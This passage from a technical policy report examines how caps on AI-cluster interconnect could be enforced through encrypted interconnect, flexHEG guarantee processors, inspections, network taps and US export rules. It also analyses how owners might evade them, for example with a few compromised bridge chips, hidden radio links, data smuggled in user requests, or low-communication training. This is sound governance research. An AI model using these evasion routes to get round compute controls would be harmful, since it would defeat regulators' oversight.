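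Separate pods also lose less time to broken chips, which could offset part of the loss in quality on a very large cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 150,000 chips and finds that splitting them into eight pods raises the share of time spent on useful work by ten percentage points.

#### Training inside the limit

With the best low-communication method, the run would take 29 times as long, occupying all 16,384 chips for more than five years at a cost of $1.1 billion. Adding pods would hardly help, because each pod would still need about a day to send its update.

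No owner would accept the other methods' slowdown of 480 times or more, because a single pod could do the whole run alone in 128 times the original time. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for the model, its gradients and the usual optimiser data. The run would take almost 24 years, but it would use no more chip time than the original, and the other 127 pods could do other work.

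Any interconnect limit can therefore slow a run by at most a factor equal to the number of pods. This maximum is close to the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would be about 780-fold, though a single pod would still need the same 24 years. A pod of 128 Rubin chips, which are faster, could finish in about six years at the same MFU.

### What the network itself costs

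Networking is a modest part of a cluster's price. A cluster costs $250,000 per H100 server, of which the server itself accounts for about $190,000, so networking can make up at most 24 per cent. A cluster of GB200 chips costs $3.9 million per 72-chip rack, of which the rack itself accounts for $3.1 million, for a maximum of 21 per cent. These are upper limits because part of the difference pays for storage and other equipment, although Epoch AI's cost model counts all of it as networking.

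The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that networking makes up about 13 per cent of the cost of a whole data centre, including the building and its power supply. Switches alone make up about 3 per cent, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report. At a total of $5.9 million per GB200 rack, networking would cost about $770,000, close to the $800,000 difference above.

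Ethernet is usually cheaper than InfiniBand. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, write that switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip cost much less than NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches and less than its Spectrum-X Ethernet switches. The Broadcom switches work with cables and optical modules from any supplier, whereas NVIDIA's customers may have to buy its more expensive modules.

Part of the difference comes from the number of ports. A Tomahawk 5 Ethernet switch has 128 ports, twice as many as NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches of the same generation. A full-speed network with three layers of switches needs 5*N*/*k* switches for *N* chips and *k* ports per switch, so 16,384 chips need 640 Ethernet switches or 1,280 InfiniBand switches. With 100,000 chips, InfiniBand would need a fourth layer of switches and one-third more optical modules. NVIDIA's next generation of InfiniBand switches,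 with 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, removed this disadvantage.

Hedgehog, whose network software runs on both NVIDIA and open switches, says open Ethernet switches cost about $600 per 800 Gb/s port, or 35 to 40 per cent of the Spectrum-X price. At that price, switches for the Llama cluster would cost about $25 million instead of $61 to 70 million. The per-port price is a vendor's claim and leaves out cables, optical modules and network cards.

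If the claim is right, open switches would save 7 to 9 per cent of the cluster's total price of $512 million. The owner would lose money only if training took more than about 8 to 10 per cent longer than on NVIDIA's Ethernet. Many builders therefore have a commercial reason to use open Ethernet even if no regulator limits the alternative.

A buyer who has to buy the governed equipment with the chips and then replace it pays for two networks. If the second network cost as much as the first, it would add at most $123 million to the cluster's price, and open switches should make it cheaper. That $123 million is more than three times the cost of the Llama run, but the owner could also use the network for every later run.

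### The cost of delay

Rebuilding and tuning a network could cost more than the new network's lower speed. The Llama cluster costs about $560,000 per day, and leaving its chips idle saves little of that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion per year to run, about a tenth of its total annual cost. A rebuild that left the Llama cluster idle for ten weeks would cost its owner almost as much as the whole training run.

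Published accounts describe what delays the building of a network better than how long the delay lasts. A three-layer network at full speed needs about 49,000 cables for 16,384 chips. In a rail-optimised layout, the cables from chips to switches can be up to 50 metres long, and Patel and Nishball call this cabling extremely time-consuming. A builder can shorten the work by placing a switch in the same rack as its chips, as Meta did, and testing those connections at the factory.

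The builder then has to adapt the software. In 2024, NVIDIA's communication library worked at full speed on NVIDIA's own networks but needed considerable engineering on Tomahawk 5 switches. Patel and Nishball argue that anyone who can spend $4 billion on a cluster of 100,000 chips can also afford the engineers. The same work takes up a larger share of a small cluster's budget, because the engineering costs don't fall in proportion to the number of chips.

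Buying switches from another vendor may also delay delivery of the chips. Patel and Nishball reported that NVIDIA moved customers up the queue for new products if they chose its Spectrum-X switches. A builder who needs the newest chips may therefore lose more time by avoiding NVIDIA's switches than the training figures indicate.

Network faults cause smaller delays during the run. In 54 days of Llama training, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, of which 35 came from switches or cables and 7 from network cards. If network faults took as long to fix as other interruptions, they took up less than 1 per cent of the 54 days. A substitute network that failed twice as often would then add less than a day to the run. But Meta had automated nearly all of its recovery, and a less experienced operator would lose more time to each fault.

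The chips don't have to sit idle for all of this delay. A builder who plans ahead can install and test the switches before the chips arrive, or start training on a poorly tuned network and improve it during the run. An owner who has to replace a network after a new rule takes effect has fewer of these options.

### Who would be deterred?

The same loss matters more to a company short of money, which mainly cares about the cost per run. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) say they know of several companies that have spent more than 80 per cent of their initial funding on AI chips. If such a company had planned to spend 80 per cent of its money on one run, a 25 per cent slowdown would use up the rest. Untuned Ethernet might make the run unaffordable, and plain TCP almost certainly would.

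Yet even this company could train a smaller model. If its network halved the useful computation, the company could still perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations with the Llama budget. That is close to the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and above the 10²⁵ at which European law requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models. A modest slowdown may therefore reduce the size of a run without preventing the company from training a powerful model.

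A company that can't get enough chips can't make up for lost speed by buying more of them. If training takes 17 per cent longer, the Llama cluster does only as much work as 14,000 chips would on the better network. The company then has to delay other projects or serve fewer users. This gives it a strong reason to hire network engineers to recover the lost speed, as DeepSeek's work on its restricted chips suggests.

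But losses of this size are common in the market. Patel and Nishball found that one of Google's H100 cloud services had an MFU 10 per cent below average for models of about 70 billion parameters and 15 to 20 per cent below for mixture-of-experts models. They did not attribute this to the network. They advised customers to pay 10 to 20 per cent less for the service, and did not suggest avoiding it.

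A company with a fixed number of chips would also have to stay within Rahman's limit on the length of a run, which is four and a half months or, if regulation slows progress, about two years. The Llama run would reach the first limit if it were slowed twofold and the second if it were slowed 11-fold. Plain TCP could slow the run enough to exceed the first limit, but no substitute network in the table would bring it close to the second.

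Scher and Thiergart consider governments that might spend over 100 per cent of the original training cost to break an agreement if they could do so secretly. A state would need about 49,000 more H100s, costing roughly $1.5 billion, to overcome a fourfold slowdown without losing time. That is 4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Export controls or the need for secrecy could be greater obstacles than the price.

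A target slowdown of 100 times therefore makes more sense for a state than for a company. It would lengthen the Llama run to 18 years, nine times Rahman's two-year maximum. In the original 67 days, the cluster could complete only 3.8 × 10²³ operations, slightly fewer than Covenant-72B required.

But a fixed slowdown doesn't guarantee a safe result, because how much training an owner can do also depends on the size of the cluster. Without a limit, the Llama cluster could complete about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in two years. A regulator who wanted to keep the total below 10²⁵ would need to slow that cluster 41-fold, or a cluster of 100,000 H100s about 250-fold. The 29-fold slowdown in the table would be too small in either case, unless the low-communication method also made the model much worse.

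## Can the limit be bound to the chips themselves?

If the chips themselves enforced the limit, a substitute network would be useless, because the chips would block fast communication with any device they could not authenticate. Researchers have worked out how chips could do this, but Ansari writes that none yet enforces such a limit. Chips already sold would also remain unrestricted unless their owners installed new firmware or extra hardware.

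The proposed method is encrypted interconnect, in which chips encrypt everything they send to one another and someone other than their owner decides which chips get the keys. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it because individual switches and network cards can't count the chips in a cluster.

### How encrypted interconnect works

Each chip has a pair of identity keys. The chip proves its identity with the private key, which never leaves the chip. The public key lets anyone encrypt a message that only this chip can read.

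The most detailed protocol comes from Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Every AI chip has a guarantee processor, a small secure processor that controls the data going in and out. A cluster then forms in seven steps:

1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others, with a unique identity number for each chip.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own chip's partners in this list.
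3. It asks an outside authority for permission to send data to them. If the authority agrees, it returns a signed certificate and the partners' public keys. It can also set a limit on the data rate or the duration.
4. The guarantee processor generates a session key, a random temporary key for encrypting its chip's traffic.
5. It encrypts the session key with each partner's public key and sends it to that partner.
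6. The partners decrypt the session key and can check that the authority has approved the sender.
7. The partners load the session key into their encryption circuits, and fast communication begins.

The switches between the chips forward encrypted packets without being able to read them. An approved group can use InfiniBand, Ethernet or direct cables, but a chip outside the group can't communicate with it over any of these because it has no session key. The guarantee processor must also block or slow unencrypted traffic, or the owner could avoid the limit by leaving encryption off.

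Switches that help combine gradients, as with NVIDIA's SHARP feature, are an exception. They have to read the data, so they would need to be approved members of the group with their own guarantee processors. A builder can avoid this by having the chips do all the combining, as they do in a ring.

In step 3, a regulator can cap the size of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version without an outside authority, in which each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys in a stored table. That version proves the chips' identities but doesn't limit their number.

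*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the chips could instead apply a size rule themselves. By default, each chip communicates only very slowly. When the owner asks a set of chips to form a cluster, the chips check that they all have the same list of members and that their combined computing speed is below a threshold. Without the first check, an owner could give different chips different lists and put one chip in two clusters.

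### What encryption costs, and what NVIDIA already encrypts

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing it with the chip's total computing capacity:

**share of capacity = data rate × operations per byte / operations per second**

Encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and its NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would therefore take about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity. PCIe traffic, at 128 gigabytes per second, would take about 0.5 per cent.

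These are order-of-magnitude estimates. In practice, dedicated circuits would handle the encryption, and they can prepare most of it before the data arrives, so they add very little delay. Current network cards encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second. If a chip had no such circuits, guarantee processors could authenticate one another with occasional random challenges, but O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure.

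NVIDIA's chips already have some of the necessary parts. According to Ansari, the H100 has secret keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, and it can use them to prove which firmware it runs. It also has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that this encryption worked only within a single server. By then, NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation, Blackwell, might encrypt NVLink as well, but had not published details.

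This encryption is part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's model and data from the cloud company and anyone else with access to the server. Confidential computing gives NVIDIA a commercial reason to add the circuits that a cluster limit would need, but it doesn't restrict how many chips customers connect. To enforce a limit, a regulator would have to control the keys and make encryption compulsory. The encryption would then have to withstand attacks by the chips' owner, and NVIDIA did not claim in 2025 that its system could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

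Petrie and Aarne developed a broader proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), for ARIA, a British research funding agency. It adds a secure enclosure around the chip and its guarantee processor. The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see if someone has opened it, or tamper-responsive, so that opening it permanently disables the chip. FlexHEG could enforce many rules, such as a cap on total training computation, and a limit on cluster size is one of the simplest.

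### Can data leave through the server's main processor?

If the limit covers only NVLink, chips can still send data over PCIe through the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to PCIe connections to deter this.

Added delay would do little to stop pods from training together. It hurts tensor parallelism, but each pod can keep that traffic internal and share only gradients with other pods. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, each chip's share of the gradient traffic between pods is about 1 gigabyte per second, while an H100's PCIe connection carries about 54. If the delay added one second to each exchange of gradients, an ordinary training step would take at most 16 per cent longer, and a DiLoCo run with 500 local steps between exchanges would take less than 0.1 per cent longer. The delay would also slow legitimate work, because chips receive their instructions over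 PCIe.

FlexHEG takes a better approach by routing all data, including PCIe traffic, through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. The host processor can then receive data only as fast as the limit allows.

The allowed rate must apply to the pod as a whole rather than to each chip. Ansari describes a proposal, from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, to restrict communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. If each chip had this allowance, a pod of 128 H100s could send 128 gigabytes per second, and ordinary training of Llama would be about 2 per cent slower. If the whole pod shared it, ordinary training would be about 130 times slower, but DiLoCo with 500 local steps would still run at full speed.

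Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second for a pod, which is 125 kilobytes per second, or about 1 kilobyte per second for each of 128 chips. To enforce it, the chips' guarantee processors would need to divide the allowance among themselves or send all outside traffic through one point.

### Could a few compromised chips connect the pods?

Bridging is the most serious weakness of a limit bound to the chips. If an owner could disable the limit on a few chips in each pod, those chips could collect the pod's gradients over its fast internal links, exchange them with other pods and distribute the average, even with the limit still working on all the other chips.

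This takes few chips, as the Llama cluster shows when divided into 128 pods of 128 H100s. Each chip had a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, and the table assumes that a bridge can use all of it.

| Method | Rate needed per pod | Bridges per pod | Bridges in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | 3 | 384 (2.3% of chips) |
| DiLoCo, 500 local steps | 0.26 GB/s | 1 | 128 (0.8% of chips) |

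If compromising one chip cost $100,000 (a figure chosen only for illustration), compromising the 128 bridges would cost about $13 million. To evade controls such as licences, an owner would have to compromise every chip, which would cost $1.6 billion.

The flexHEG reports contain several partial answers. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each chip uses one session key for all its partners, because training often sends the same data to many chips. A compromised chip therefore has its partners' keys and could forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips should occasionally use their private keys to sign what they have sent. This would expose forgeries, but a bridge can work without forging anything, since it is allowed to read the pod's gradients.

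Another answer is to record where data comes from. In a related design for counting computation, every guarantee processor attaches a log to the data it sends, listing the chips that contributed to it and how much each has computed. Data from outside the cluster needs an auditor's explanation or is delayed. Petrie and Aarne think that even a delay of seconds could hinder parallel training across separate clusters.

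That may be true of ordinary training, but with DiLoCo 500 local steps take 52 minutes, so a ten-second delay would add only about 0.3 per cent to that time. A compromised chip could also label the averaged gradients as its own. They have the same size and format as ordinary gradients, so the other chips would be unlikely to reject them.

Smaller pods would force an owner to compromise more chips. With eight chips per pod, the same cluster would need 2,048 bridges. But eight H100s have too little memory to hold Llama at two bytes per parameter, so pods this small would also prevent legitimate use of large models.

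The defence therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to compromise even one chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that tamper-evident seals and cameras will make it hard to alter a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. But an owner who builds bridges needs to alter only about 1 per cent of them, and Petrie and Aarne note that a company could report a few altered chips as lost. They also think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Altering chips may still be too risky for a company that fears whistleblowers and random inspections.

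### How can an owner replace broken chips?

A fixed set would slowly shrink as chips failed, unless the owner had a secure way to update the list of permitted chips.

A size rule largely avoids this problem. If chips may form any cluster below the threshold, the owner can remove a broken chip, install a new one and re-form the cluster without asking a regulator. Petrie and colleagues propose one chip per enclosure, so that technicians can replace chips as they do now.

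But chips that can change clusters could carry data between them in memory. Petrie and Aarne's design for counting computation starts by turning every chip off and on again, which erases its memory. A limit on cluster size would need to do the same each time a cluster forms. The owner would then have to reload the model after replacing a chip, so the limit must allow for fast reloading.

Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but nobody should open them after installation, even to replace a failed chip. A manufacturer could instead put spare chips inside. This is easier in a rack such as the NVL72, where switches connect every chip to every other, than in Google's grid networks, where a failed chip disrupts its neighbours' routes.

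### How would an owner load a model?

A strict limit makes it harder to load models, so Petrie and colleagues suggest averaging the rate over several days. An owner could then move data quickly at the beginning and end of a job.

At 1 megabit per second, this isn't enough, because the limit would allow only 76 gigabytes in a week and Llama 3.1 405B takes up 812 gigabytes. To let the owner load it once a week, the regulator would have to raise the average to about 11 megabits per second. The best low-communication method in the earlier comparison would then be less than three times slower than without a limit, instead of 29 times slower.

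Petrie and colleagues propose two exceptions that do less damage. Chips could save and reload backups at full speed as long as only the same cluster can decrypt them, which would also solve the reloading problem after a repair. The guarantee processor could also lift the limit for work that a regulator has approved and signed, such as answering users with a model known to be safe. But a company that updates its models every week would need a new signature each time, and its services would depend on how quickly the regulator worked.

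Capping only outgoing data might be simpler. Pods that can't send their gradients can't train together, even if they can receive data quickly. Loading a model into a pod would then need no exception, but copying a newly trained model out would still be slow.

Some legitimate users, such as providers of the largest models and scientists who run large simulations, would still need permission for a larger cluster.

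### Firmware, added hardware or new silicon

A regulator could place the limit in the firmware of existing chips, in hardware added to the server, or in newly designed chips. These options differ in how quickly they could be introduced, how secure they are, and whether a builder could still escape the limit by replacing a part.

| Place | Lead time | Who must cooperate | Works on chips already sold? | Could a builder escape by replacing a part? |
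|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Shortest; up to 2 to 4 years for full flexHEG | Chip maker | Yes, if the owner installs it | No, but the protection is weaker |
| Added processor, card or enclosure | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Makers of the added parts and data-centre operators | Yes, if the owner accepts it | Yes, unless the enclosure or the chip prevents it |
| New silicon | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Chip maker | No | No |

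#### Firmware

NVIDIA's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for tasks such as security and chip management, and at least one of them can access the entire chip. New firmware for these processors could enforce a limit without new hardware. The chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an owner can't easily install a version without the limit.

Firmware can't add missing circuits, so a chip without NVLink encryption circuits would have to use the weaker random challenges. A skilled attacker with physical access may also be able to defeat the signature check, although newer chips can include defences against this.

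The greater difficulty is that owners can decline an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring chips to obtain a new licence regularly and making each licence valid only for recent firmware. This works only if the chip already has firmware that checks for licences. For chips already in use, somebody would have to confirm that the owner had installed the update that adds this check.

#### Added hardware

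Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outsiders to modify, partly because buyers can already install another maker's card, as Amazon does in its NVL72 racks. They estimate that an outside group could develop a working flexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. A tamper-evident enclosure alone could be ready in one to three years.

However, a builder could also replace the governed card or send data through a different one, such as the DPUs in Cisco's racks. This kind of limit doesn't depend on governed switches, but it still depends on a part that a builder can replace.

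An enclosure that holds both the chip and the guarantee processor makes replacement much harder, because the builder has to open it without disabling the chip. Existing enclosures protect small security devices, so designers would have to adapt them to chips that give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A chip maker could also pair each chip with one guarantee processor so that neither works without the other. Without this pairing, Petrie and colleagues warn, smugglers could divert chips before anyone adds the guarantee processor. Pairing requires changes to the chip, so outsiders can't provide it.

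#### New silicon

If the guarantee processor is built into the AI chip, the chip itself enforces the limit, so replacing the switches, cables or network cards does not remove it. Diverting unrestricted chips is also harder, because the factory makes the guarantee processor together with the rest of the chip.

This option is the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the function to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become unimportant for developing the most advanced models. If chip makers began now, the process would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari is more pessimistic. He rates networking limits in chips as "speculative", his lowest category, but considers external limits on cluster size achievable in the near term.

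A limit in the chip would also be harder for other countries to trust. NVIDIA keeps its designs secret, and a foreign government might suspect a hidden way to spy on its chips or switch them off. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Ansari adds that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much speed is lost by passing all data through it.

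### Chips already sold

Limits built into new chips don't affect chips that owners already have. The older chips lack approved keys, so they can't join an encrypted cluster, but they can still communicate with one another over any network. A substitute network would therefore remain useful to anyone with enough older chips.

Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows about 2.3-fold each year. At that rate, if the first chips with the limit arrived in three years, owners would by then have about 12 times as much unrestricted computing power as today. If every chip sold after that had the limit, the unrestricted share of total computing power would fall to about a fifth within two more years.

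But a falling share is reassuring only if the regulator is mainly concerned with the most advanced models of the day. Older chips can still complete a training run of a given size. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days.

Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest setting the permitted cluster size in relation to existing unrestricted chips. Preventing new chips from forming clusters of a certain speed achieves little if anyone can build an equally fast cluster from old chips. To set a lower limit, a regulator would first have to find the old chips and persuade or force their owners to add firmware or hardware.

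## Can inspection or export law catch a substitute network?

Inspectors who can enter a building have a good chance of finding a large substitute network, but they could miss one built only for low-communication training. The newest US export rule counts the computing power a customer can use, regardless of how the chips are connected, so a customer can't avoid it by changing the network. However, the rule applies only to certain customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs accurate records from data centres to enforce it.

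### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors can rely on an interconnect limit only if they know about every link that leaves a pod. How much equipment they have to find depends on how the owner wants to train. The table shows the amount for the Llama cluster of 16,384 H100s, divided into 128 pods.

| Training between pods | Equipment the owner would have to add | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
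| Any kind, at full speed | About 640 switches and 49,000 cables | Supply records and a simple visit |
| Ordinary data parallelism | Three to six 400 Gb/s links per pod and fewer than 20 switches | Port and cable counts |
| Low-communication training | One 1 Gb/s link per pod and a few ordinary switches, or a radio in each pod | Thorough searches and cameras |

Inspectors would count links by listing every port on the servers and switches and tracing the cable in each one. Both ends of a cable should be in the same pod unless the cable leads to the equipment that enforces the limit. The count has to include storage and management ports, because the DPUs in Cisco's racks have their own fast network.

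Inspectors can search a sample of pods, because a hidden link is useful only if other pods have one too. If an owner has secretly connected half of the 128 pods, inspectors who search five at random have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one link. If the owner has connected only eight pods, or 1,024 chips, inspectors would have to search 39 for a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that a search always finds the link and that the owner can't remove it first. Unplugging a cable takes seconds, so visits have to be unannounced, and cameras have to cover the time between them.

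Scher and Thiergart worry about a hidden 500 Mb/s radio link. It would carry 62.5 megabytes per second, which is 500 times their limit and slightly more than a pod would need to train Llama with Covenant-72B's settings. The link would have no cable to trace, port counts would miss it, and cameras probably would too, so the main defence would be the metal enclosure that Scher and Thiergart suggest around each pod.

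Supply records are most useful for detecting the largest substitute networks. A buyer of 640 fast switches has to order them from a few companies, and limited supply makes such orders easier to notice. A few ordinary Ethernet switches are not evidence of a hidden cluster, because offices commonly use them.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The chips have a narrower supply chain, and distributed training can make many separate sites work as one. In the simplest version, inspectors count the declared chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure no chips leave. This doesn't show how the chips are connected, but it limits how many chips could be at the other end of a hidden link.

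Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also expose a hidden network, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. Connecting 128 pods would take several people who know what the cables are for.

### What a network tap records

A network tap copies the data on a link. The simplest kind is an optical splitter, a passive part that diverts some of the light in a fibre. Inspectors could use taps to check what passes over the links they know about, but owners won't let them read customers' requests or a model's parameters.

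Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way around this. (I/O means input and output.) They would place a "secure gateway device" on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. A gateway decrypts incoming traffic and passes it to the device.
2. The device replaces the parts of each packet's header that could contain a hidden message, and evens out the timing between packets.
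3. It computes a hash of the contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Inspectors receive only the hash.
4. The owner stores the full data.
5. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

Outgoing traffic passes through the same stages in reverse. Inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

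The design by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't require the two sides to trust the same processor. This matters because, according to a survey they cite, no single technique can reliably show that a chip has no hidden functions if a capable state might have tampered with it. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that they receive only correct hashes. The two sides generate the random numbers for the packet headers together, so neither can choose them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

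#### Links without a tap

The design assumes that no unrecorded links exist. Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring of the building to force all traffic through the device, and do not try to solve the problem of secret communication equipment. Taps can therefore supplement a physical inspection but can't replace it.

The device also doesn't record traffic between chips inside the data centre. If an owner connected 128 pods in one building with a substitute network, no gradients would pass through the device. It is meant to stop the owner from secretly taking the results out of the data centre. If inspectors asked about a transfer as large as Llama's parameters, the owner would have to explain it. Cankaya and colleagues say taps between the chips could add protection, and plan to publish a separate analysis of them.

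Inspectors could instead put a device at the edge of each pod, where it would also record any updates the pods exchanged over declared links. This would work well with an interconnect limit, which would keep the records small. At 1 Mb/s, a pod can send at most 11 gigabytes per day, so the owner would have to store only about 4 terabytes per year for each direction. Ordinary training would produce about 11 million gigabytes per day.

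Even then, an owner could hide data in requests that appear to come from users. Cankaya and colleagues do not restrict this, because users can write anything they like. The limit on the data rate would still restrict how much an owner could send this way.

### Sites closed to inspectors

Inspectors can combine all these methods at a cooperative site, where the main remaining doubt is whether they have missed a small hidden link. At a closed site, they have only outside evidence, such as sales records, customs data, power use and former employees' accounts. Some of this evidence may become easier to get. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

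Chips could also prove their location remotely by responding to servers in known places, because the response time limits how far away a chip can be. Scher and Thiergart note that this needs new chips or an added processor, and that an owner who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

All this evidence can show how many chips there are and where they are, but not whether they are connected by InfiniBand, by a substitute network or not at all. A regulator without access therefore has to assume that all the chips at a site can work together. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. So a rule for closed sites is easier to apply if it is based on computing power rather than network links.

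### The data-rate threshold of 2022

US export law initially used a threshold that depended on a chip's links. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of a chip to China only if it exceeded a threshold for computing power and had a total data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second across all its connections to other chips, counting both directions. NVIDIA's A100 reached that rate with NVLink alone.

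A seller could therefore keep a chip's full computing power and slow its connections. NVIDIA's H800 has 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and 128 of PCIe, or 528 in total. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on these chips and, as described earlier, lost little speed.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the bureau replaced the interconnect speed criterion with performance density (computing power divided by chip area) as part of an effort to close loopholes. The threshold for computing power remained, so the H800 needed a licence regardless of its interconnect speed.

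The limit on performance density prevents sellers from offering small chips that each stay below the threshold for computing power but are just as powerful in large numbers. Sellers also have to notify BIS before they export certain chips that fall slightly below the new thresholds.

The 2022 rule is the closest thing to a real test of a limit on communication speed, and sellers and buyers both adapted quickly. But the test was mild, because the H800's NVLink kept a little less than half the H100's speed and buyers could add as many InfiniBand cards as they liked. The failure of the 2022 threshold shows that slowing one kind of link achieves little when a buyer can add another. It doesn't show that an interconnect limit of 1 Mb/s per pod would fail too, since that limit would be far stricter.

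### Counting computing power instead

The newest US rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule responds to a practice described in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in which companies based in China that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in other countries' data centres.

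The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

TPP stands for total processing performance. For one chip, it is:

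**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. National Law Review calculates how many chips exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
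|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At an MFU of 40 per cent, 758 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations in 39 days and 10²⁵ in almost 13 months. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would take them four years. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster 2.7 times the threshold. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than those of the leading developers, but a customer willing to wait could still train a powerful model without reaching the threshold.

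This calculation does not depend on the network, so a group of 758 H100s has the same TPP with InfiniBand, Ethernet, direct cables or no connection at all. A builder who replaces governed switches with ordinary ones gains nothing under the rule, and inspectors don't need to find any cables.

The disadvantage of counting chips is that it doesn't distinguish training from answering users, which an interconnect limit is mainly meant to do. A company that rents 1,000 H100s exceeds the threshold whether it uses them for training or to run a chatbot. The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It excludes any system that generates text, images or other content.

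#### Who and what the rule leaves out

The rule does not cap cluster size in general. A company from a country not on the list can rent or build a cluster of any size, unless it trains or provides models for a covered company. National Law Review also points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because the chips there have not been exported.

A company in China may also be able to buy some advanced chips directly. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider individual applications to sell China certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, including chips as fast as the H200. The conditions published in the Federal Register cap a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to US customers. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

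### What counts as linked?

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting its chips between buildings. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the connection can be physical or digital. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also mentions sites that balance workloads or replicate data.

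None of these descriptions includes a minimum data rate like the 25 Gb/s in the draft agreement that Rahman studied. A customer therefore can't escape the US rule by using slow links, but it is less clear which data centres count as linked.

Some cases are easy to catch. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel that distance in fibre, which is long compared with the delays inside a building but short compared with a training step of several seconds.

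Such connections are becoming more common because large clusters need more power and space than one site can provide. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to link sites. A fast link between two sites will therefore become weaker evidence of an attempt to avoid a limit.

Low-communication training is probably covered too, because two sites training the same model share a workload even if they exchange only one update an hour.

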